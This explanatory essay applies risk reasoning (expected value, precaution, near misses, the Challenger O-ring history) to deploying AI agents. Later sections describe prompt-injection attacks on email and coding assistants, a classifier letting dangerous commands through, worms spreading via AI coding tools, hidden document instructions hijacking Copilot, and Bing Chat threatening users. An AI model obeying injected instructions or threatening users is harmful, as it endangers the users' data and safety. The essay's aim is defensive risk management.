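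The firm should spend at most $45,000 on measuring the 10%. If it could find out in advance whether the attack was coming, it would isolate the agent only in the one year in ten when it was, and its expected cost would fall from $100,000 to $55,000. A real test is imperfect, so it is worth less. Suppose the firm hires testers who would find a working attack 80% of the time when attackers are going to find one. If they find nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the 10% to 2.2%, and the firm can do without isolation. Testers who would find the attack only half the time could lower the figure no further than 5.3%. The firm would then isolate the agent whatever they reported, so it shouldn't pay them.

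### When nobody can undo the loss

Comparing the expected loss with the price of preventing it works when a firm can absorb the loss. If one leak would bankrupt the firm, the owner may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to prevent a leak, as people do when they insure a house against fire.

Irreversible losses give a further reason for caution, because waiting keeps a choice open, an advantage economists call option value. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that a clinic would gain $300,000 over two years by connecting an agent to its patients' records, but there is a 10% chance that the agent has a flaw that will expose the records, at a cost of $2 million. Connecting it now has an expected gain of $300,000 − $200,000 = $100,000. If a year of testing would reveal the flaw, the clinic could instead wait, giving up half the benefit, and connect the agent only if it is sound. The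 expected gain from waiting is 0.9 × $150,000 = $135,000, which is higher.

If disconnecting a flawed agent would undo the harm and limit the total loss to $100,000, the clinic should connect the agent at once, because the expected gain would be $260,000. Waiting is also worthwhile only if it produces evidence, since a clinic that spent the year without testing anything would give up the benefit and learn nothing.

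Comparing expected losses fails when a possible loss has no limit. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would justify any precaution, but the precaution may carry its own tiny chance of an unlimited loss, and then the comparison has no answer. One alternative, which decision theorists call maximin, is to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A firm that followed this rule would isolate its agent even if the chance of a leak were one in a billion, and its staff would never fly. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule suited only unusual situations, where people can't estimate the probabilities, some outcomes are intolerable, and the safe option already gives them nearly everything they care about.

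The precautionary principle is a looser rule that has entered many treaties and laws. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one reason for delay but doesn't specify how much to do. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, went further by calling for precautions even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

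In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that strong versions like this one give no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator who delays a medicine protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. A firm that stops an agent from handling its email gives the work back to employees, who also fall for fraudulent messages. A rule against every step that might do harm would forbid both acting and not acting. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry more about vivid dangers such as air crashes than about heat waves. He accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify a large expense, but wants regulators to consider the risks on all sides.

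The essay *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, on the site Reducing Suffering, gives an example of a strict rule blocking an improvement. Paper mills could replace chlorine, at no cost, with a new bleaching agent that will take years to study fully. If the new chemical is probably less harmful, the mills should switch now, but a rule that presumes harm until someone proves safety would keep them on chlorine. The essay recommends estimating the expected harm of each option, however roughly.

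Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle doesn't ignore such trade-offs or demand that anyone eliminate all risk. In his view, it makes a firm responsible for investigating the dangers of its product before anyone comes to harm. A regulator can apply such a rule, which answers the charge of paralysis. But the regulator still has to decide how much proof is enough. No company can show by testing alone that a catastrophe is rarer than one in a billion uses, so a regulator who demanded that would in effect ban the product.

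Precaution is easiest to defend when the harm is irreversible, its probability can't be estimated, and avoiding it means giving up fairly little. In *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026), the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers apply a similar idea to AI. They would let lower-risk uses advance faster but require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

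### Reporting belief and plausibility

The firm's 10% has another weakness, which is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates for unprecedented events, but Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, would keep the numbers and ask for more of them. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an apocalypse.)

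Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- Belief measures the evidence for a star. You know of one side in six, so your belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against a star. Two sides are certainly blank, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
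- Probability, if you go by the sides you have seen, is 1/3, or 33%.

The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you looked at them, all three figures would become the same. Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: the evidence for (1/6 for the die), the evidence against (2/6) and ignorance (3/6).

Ordinary probability has no separate measure of ignorance. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a man of murder. A jury with no other evidence has an 80% belief in his guilt, but the other 20% doesn't support his innocence, because an unreliable accusation gives no information either way.

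Lohn applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 0.1%, and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. Lohn calculates probability as the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it. On that formula, both groups could see the same 0.05% evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptics would also see 49.95% against it and count the remaining half as ignorance. The worried group would see only 0.15% against it and count 99.8% as ignorance. The groups would then disagree about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe, and knowing that would help a policymaker more than knowing that their estimates differ by a factor of 250. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups actually reasoned this way, and their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

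The formula can give misleading results when there is little evidence. If you had seen only one side of the die and it had a star, the evidence for would be 1/6 and the evidence against would be zero, so the formula would give a probability of 100%. Laplace's method gives a more sensible 67%.

Combining experts' judgments is even harder. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another, working from separate evidence, is 20% confident. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If both count the rest as evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief drops to between 3% and 4%, and the plausibility is either 4% or 32%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn admits that having several rules that give such different results is an important shortcoming. Lohn also admits that experts may be less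 accurate with these figures than with probabilities, which they have practised more.

The method is still useful to our firm, which needs to compare the chance of a working attack with the break-even of 3.3%. If belief and plausibility are both above that figure, the firm should isolate the agent, and if both are below it, it shouldn't. If belief is 2% and plausibility is 40%, the decision depends on what the firm doesn't know, which a single estimate of 10% would not show. This comparison treats belief and plausibility as lower and upper limits on the probability, which Lohn warns may be wrong when experts conflict. Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking them to rate separately the strength of the evidence for the event and against it.

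### Fixed requirements and probability estimates

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five older industries: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the failure is.

Some safety rules require engineers to assume a failure and check whether the design can cope. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, and the manufacturer can't escape this rule by showing that engines hardly ever fail then. The designers of a nuclear reactor have to show that its core would survive a sudden breach in the cooling system even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time.

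Fixed safety requirements cover only accidents listed in advance. At Three Mile Island in 1979, equipment faults and human errors triggered one another in a way that analysts using this traditional method had struggled to foresee. The nuclear industry had begun using probability estimates on a large scale in 1975 and relied on them more after the accident. Its analysts now trace thousands of possible sequences of events. They estimate how often the core would be damaged, how likely radioactive material is to escape, and then how it would affect people and the environment.

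Banks estimate how much they could lose on an ordinary bad day, but regulators also make them show that they would survive a specified severe recession. To certify that a submarine will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, inspectors in the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, accept only evidence that someone can verify, such as test results and records of where the steel came from. They reject probability estimates because nobody can verify them. Engineers have still used probabilities to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries, for which they lacked verifiable evidence.

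The two methods overlap. Nuclear engineers plan for "credible" accidents, and deciding which accidents are credible requires some judgement of how likely they are. But the industry makes that judgement once and in public, so no company can slightly lower its estimate whenever a precaution gets expensive.

Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for advanced AI. They concede that fixed guarantees are hard to give for today's models, because developers train them instead of designing their parts, and nobody can prove how a model will respond to every input. They therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers can verify are safe.

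A firm that owns an agent can make some progress without waiting for that research, because the software around the model is ordinary software. The firm could require that an agent that reads strangers' mail can contact only addresses on an approved list. An engineer can check this in the network settings without predicting what the model will do. This rule turns Willison's advice about the three dangerous abilities into a fixed requirement, so the firm needs probability estimates only for the remaining risks, such as an unforeseen way to contact other addresses.

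### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a harder version of the firm's problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

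Some causes of the delay won't go away with time alone. Companies keep much of what they know about their models private, and tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves afterwards. Bengio and colleagues also warn that testers who find no risks haven't shown that the risks are low, particularly if they had little time or limited access.

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress from California opposed a state bill on AI safety, partly because nobody had yet observed the harms it aimed to prevent. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a high standard of evidence is self-defeating. They think existing evidence is skewed because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the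 problem but never published a report that others could learn from. The evidence also tends to look good until a disaster happens. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. This comparison shows that such calls can be dishonest, but not that those about AI are. By the 1960s, doctors had counted the deaths of many smokers, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

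Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen measures, including a register of the most advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports.

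Process rules also burden developers. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, and answer complaints about heavier duties by noting that the largest developers have already promised to carry out many of them. This is less reassuring for small companies that have made no such promises, although a threshold based on computing power or cost would exempt most of them.

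*Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, by the pseudonymous engineer prof serious (2026), raises the opposite worry, that rules against speculative harms can prevent the experiments that would show how large a risk is, so the uncertainty used to justify the rules persists. The essay proposes an observatory that would collect data on how people use AI, as well as reports of incidents and near misses (events that came close to a failure but caused little or no harm). The observatory would have a direct line to authorities that could quickly restrict a dangerous use.

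These positions are closer than they sound, because both sides want a duty to report incidents, and such a duty doesn't prevent any experiments. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) also calls for an independently verified system to track harms from AI. The two sides disagree mainly about failures that give no warning. An observatory can learn from the first few password leaks and act before there are thousands. If a catastrophe has no smaller versions to learn from, a government has to decide from an argument, as reactor designers do when they assume that the cooling system has already failed.

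### Measures that help either way

Some precautions are worth their price whether or not the feared risk is real, and they can also reduce the cost of guessing wrong about that risk. Suppose our firm can make its passwords and access keys expire after an hour. This costs $20,000 a year and saves $25,000 in thefts unrelated to AI, so the firm should do it even if its agent never leaks anything. Suppose it also halves the cost of a leak, because stolen passwords soon stop working. The expected loss without isolation then falls from $200,000 to $100,000, and the break-even chance of a working attack rises from 3.3% to 10%.

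*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) presents a guide that recommends the same approach to governments. Where officials can't estimate probabilities reliably, they can still reduce weaknesses, limit how far harm spreads, and keep the ability to change course. For example, a hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared for a flood and for a cyberattack, whether or not the attack is AI-assisted.

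Narayanan and Kapoor made resilience of this kind their main answer to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and warned that drastic measures against superintelligent AI could make matters much worse. They returned to the subject in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with that essay, quotes it as saying that "extraordinary" interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

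Resilience measures would help in every scenario, but only if someone pays for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience depends on governments being good at ordinary policymaking, and that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Officials find it easier to justify restrictions on a few AI companies than changes across a whole society.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* raises a more basic objection. It predicts that AI systems will begin to improve themselves within two to ten years, and will soon be so capable that their current limits will no longer be any reassurance. If progress is gradual, hospitals and banks will have time to strengthen their defences as new attacks appear. If the paper's forecast is right, backups and expiring passwords will still be worth having, but they won't protect anyone from the loss the AI Futures Project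 fears most.

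## What a long quiet period does to judgement

Suppose the firm isolates its email assistant, and three years pass without a leak. Those years are no evidence that the isolation was unnecessary, because an isolated assistant would have leaked nothing whether or not anyone had found a working attack. Three years without an attack would have taught the firm little even if it had not isolated the assistant. If it had estimated the chance of a working attack at 10% a year, it should have expected a 73% chance of seeing none in three years. Yet its staff will probably feel much safer than they did at the start, and somebody will ask why the firm still pays $100,000 a year to prevent something that never happens. The investigation of the Challenger accident shows how that feeling of safety can replace a sound first judgement.

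### The O-rings on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traces the problem back to 1977. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the rings, but in a pressure test that year, the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other instead of pressing together. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol, the manufacturer, didn't think the test showed a serious problem, and nobody redesigned the joint.

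On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. Managers did not discuss the damage at the review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall officially accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed, which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. The following March NASA waived its rule requiring a backup, but many managers continued to describe the second ring as a backup.

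A flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in a laboratory. NASA therefore accepted some erosion on future flights, with a margin of about 5%, although the original design had allowed no erosion. In April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. The joint's second ring held the gas back but lost 0.032 inches.

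Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, then declared the problem a "launch constraint", which was meant to stop launches until somebody had solved it or shown that it would not recur. He waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. Challenger took off without a recorded waiver because the tracking system wrongly listed the problem as closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol had proposed closing it in December, while he and his colleagues were still looking for a solution. He told the Commission that he did so because he had been asked to.

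The launch was also much colder than any before it, with the joints at about 31°F compared with a previous low of 53°F. Thiokol's engineers warned the night before that the cold might stiffen the rubber, but according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay. The managers had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings, which ran from 53 to 75°F, and had seen no pattern. When the undamaged flights are included, all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about one in 300.

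### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at about one in 100, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

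The shuttle's own record could not settle whether the engineers or the managers were right. It had flown 24 times without an accident, which had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and was almost certain if the managers were. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate was one in eight. NASA's range safety officer had used a larger reference class, solid-fuel rockets, and counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about one in 24. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate a little below one in 100. Because the shuttle had two boosters, he doubled these rates to estimate its risk from booster failure.

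NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. With a crew on board, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, about one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

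Feynman also attacked officials' claim that the O-rings had "a safety factor of three". They based it on the gas having burned only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. Nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than others, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. The formula for predicting erosion missed some of the data points it was fitted to by a factor of two.

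Feynman found the same loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on the day of the accident. American aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA had come to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Some of this may have been reasonable, since Feynman granted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. But a record without failures is weak evidence of safety if the people who keep it can change what counts as a failure.

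### Vaughan's account and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent most of a decade studying the archives of the Challenger accident. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that she began by checking whether the rule violations in the Commission's report amounted to misconduct. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), concluded that much of what looked like rule-breaking had followed NASA's procedures, because managers had signed official waivers. She called the process the normalisation of deviance. A group notices a departure from what it expected, finds a reason to accept it, and then judges the next departure against that one, so each step seems small to the people taking it.

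The Commission had put more weight on communication. The people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because people who see a problem as routine will report it as routine. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing on the O-rings identified cold as a concern. By the time it reached the highest level of review, it was a single page that did not mention temperature.

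Vaughan's idea fits the engineers less well, because they grew more alarmed during the same flights that reassured their managers. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in July 1985 that the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with "HELP!" A culture that everyone shared can't explain why the engineers and managers disagreed. Schedule pressure and the worried engineers' lack of power to stop a launch explain it better. Vaughan's book covers such pressures, but people often quote her phrase without mentioning them.

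The phrase is also easier to apply after a disaster than before one. In 1984 an engineer with experience of the Titan rocket told Mulloy that gas had routinely broken through the putty protecting Titan's O-rings in ground tests too, and that Titan had flown over a thousand such joints without a failure. The engineer still thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. Engineers who accept a departure from the design are therefore sometimes right, but NASA had a clear sign that it was wrong when the erosion in April 1985 exceeded the limit managers had used to justify flying.

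### What a lucky escape is evidence of

Every flight with a burned ring was a near miss, and people often draw the wrong lesson from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. In another experiment, two groups received the same failure data before choosing between a riskier and a safer option, and the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses was more likely to take the risk. Reading about the near misses had lowered the risk that people felt, which Dillon and Tinsley distinguish from the risk that they would calculate.

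Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's response to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Those who saw it as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as one that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

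Either description can mislead, and a calculation is a better guide. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its email assistant is weak. A weak assistant tries to send out a password in response to one hostile email in 100. Otherwise the assistant is strong, and does so for one in 10,000. A filter on outgoing mail stops half of these attempts. If nothing has leaked after 100 hostile emails, and the firm knows nothing else, the chance that the assistant is weak falls from 10% to about 6%.

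Then somebody opens the log and finds that the filter blocked one attempt. A weak assistant would have produced one blocked attempt and no leaks 18% of the time, and a strong one 0.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 37, so the chance that the assistant is weak rises to 80%. The firm used the same 100 emails in both calculations, but in the first it counted a near miss as an ordinary success.

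A near miss should lower the estimate when it reveals that a safeguard works better than expected. Suppose testers who already know how to fool the model make 20 attempts and the filter stops them all. The firm has learned nothing new about the model, but a filter that missed half of all attempts would have had only a one in a million chance of stopping all 20, so the risk of a leak is lower than the firm thought. The estimate should stay the same when chance alone prevented the harm and the odds were already well known, as when a hurricane turns away from a town that will face the same risk next year.

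In April 1985, the second O-ring in a nozzle joint held, which was a little reassuring about backups in such joints. But it was much more important that the first ring had failed to seal, because the calculation of 0.090 inches had relied on it always sealing.

### Clicking "yes" fifty times

People whose job is to catch failures also become less careful during a long quiet period. Many coding agents ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they can be critical when they stop to read.

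To measure how much they miss, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. After 50 harmless prompts, as many as 6% of commands could still be dangerous, so the testers' experience in the session gave them little reason to relax.

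Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. It reported that auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Still, developers guarding their own work could do three times as well as these testers and still miss more than half of the dangerous commands. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it let 11% of the commands through.

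Many users had already weakened the checks themselves. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

### From O-rings to AI agents

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended an essay of the same name by Johann Rehberger, the researcher who later broke auto mode. Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that let AI models take consequential actions. Because these actions usually go well, companies become less careful or stop checking, and so "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

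The comparison is good but not exact. NASA began with a standard of no erosion and measured each departure from it. Most companies have never written down how often their agent may obey a stranger, so they have no standard to drift from. Models have also become harder to fool, as the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code suggest, so part of the growing trust is deserved. Rehberger's criticism applies to a company that drops human approval because nothing has gone wrong yet, but not to one that drops it after measuring how little it catches.

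A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) used the essay to support his forecast of a "Challenger disaster" for coding-agent security in 2026. He said he takes this risk himself, giving agents almost complete control of his computer and thinking "oh, it's fine" each time they don't wipe it. The worst version he imagined was a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to every software package that its victims can publish.

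By early December 2026 much of this had happened separately. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) described a worm in npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, that steals developers' keys and spreads through AI coding assistants. In August another worm, ChainDrop, infected 444 packages with about two billion combined monthly downloads. *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) explained that a developer could catch it just by opening a project. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) was calling such attacks ordinary. A researcher had also shown that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into new documents.

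But ChainDrop and the worms like it spread by stealing publishing keys, which doesn't require fooling a model. No prompt injection was publicly known to have caused a loss on the scale Willison had in mind. In August he wrote that he hoped to be proved wrong, and with less than four weeks left, the prediction looked more likely to fail than come true. But he had not said how much damage would count, so people could still disagree in January about whether it had come true.

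### Warnings that never expire

Willison admitted in the same post that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, and that every six months it doesn't happen. This habit is the opposite error to NASA's. A long quiet period is strong evidence against a confident warning but only weak evidence against a modest one. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance in each half-year should abandon that estimate after eight half-years without the event, because the estimate implies only a 1 in 256 chance of so long a wait. If they had said 10% each time, the chance would be 43%, and they could reasonably keep their estimate.

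A forecaster may also renew a warning because the danger has grown. Willison could correctly say that coding agents have far more access in 2026 than they had in 2023. This argument is convincing if he would have accepted a drop in access as a reason to worry less.

Warnings that never expire cost money, because the precautions they justify keep accumulating, and they may also lead people to stop listening. The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. When Fran threatened the coast later that year, the researchers found no sign that the false alarm had made residents less willing to leave. But those residents knew that Bertha was real and had hit somebody else. People may lose patience sooner with a warning about an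 attack that has never hit anyone.

### Deciding in advance what quiet will mean

It is easy to make either error if people decide what the evidence means after they have seen it. The firm with the outgoing filter could instead write a page on the day it makes its first estimate, with these entries:

1. **What counts.** A failure is any password that leaves the firm, and a near miss is any attempt that the filter stops. Nobody may narrow these definitions later, and familiar near misses stay on the list. NASA's reviews tracked only anomalies outside its previous experience, so the erosion dropped out of sight once it was common.
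2. **How much quiet lowers the estimate.** About 170 hostile emails with no leak and no blocked attempt would bring the chance of a weak assistant down from 10% to 2%. At 200 such emails a year, that takes ten months. If nobody reads the filter's log, it takes 340 emails and twenty months. A firm that has isolated its assistant would have to send the same emails to an unisolated copy holding fake passwords.
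3. **Which near misses raise it.** One blocked attempt in the first 100 emails raises the chance to 80%, so a single one reopens the decision the same day.
4. **When to look again.** The firm sets a date, and it looks earlier if it changes the model, gives the assistant more access, or learns of a newly published attack. The count of quiet emails then starts again from zero.
5. **Who may make an exception.** Somebody who doesn't run the assistant has to approve it, and it lapses on a stated date. Mulloy both imposed the launch constraint and waived it, and the top levels of NASA apparently never knew that it existed.
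6. **When the warning expires.** If the 170 emails pass quietly and none of the changes in the fourth entry has occurred, the firm drops the precaution unless somebody produces new evidence for keeping it.
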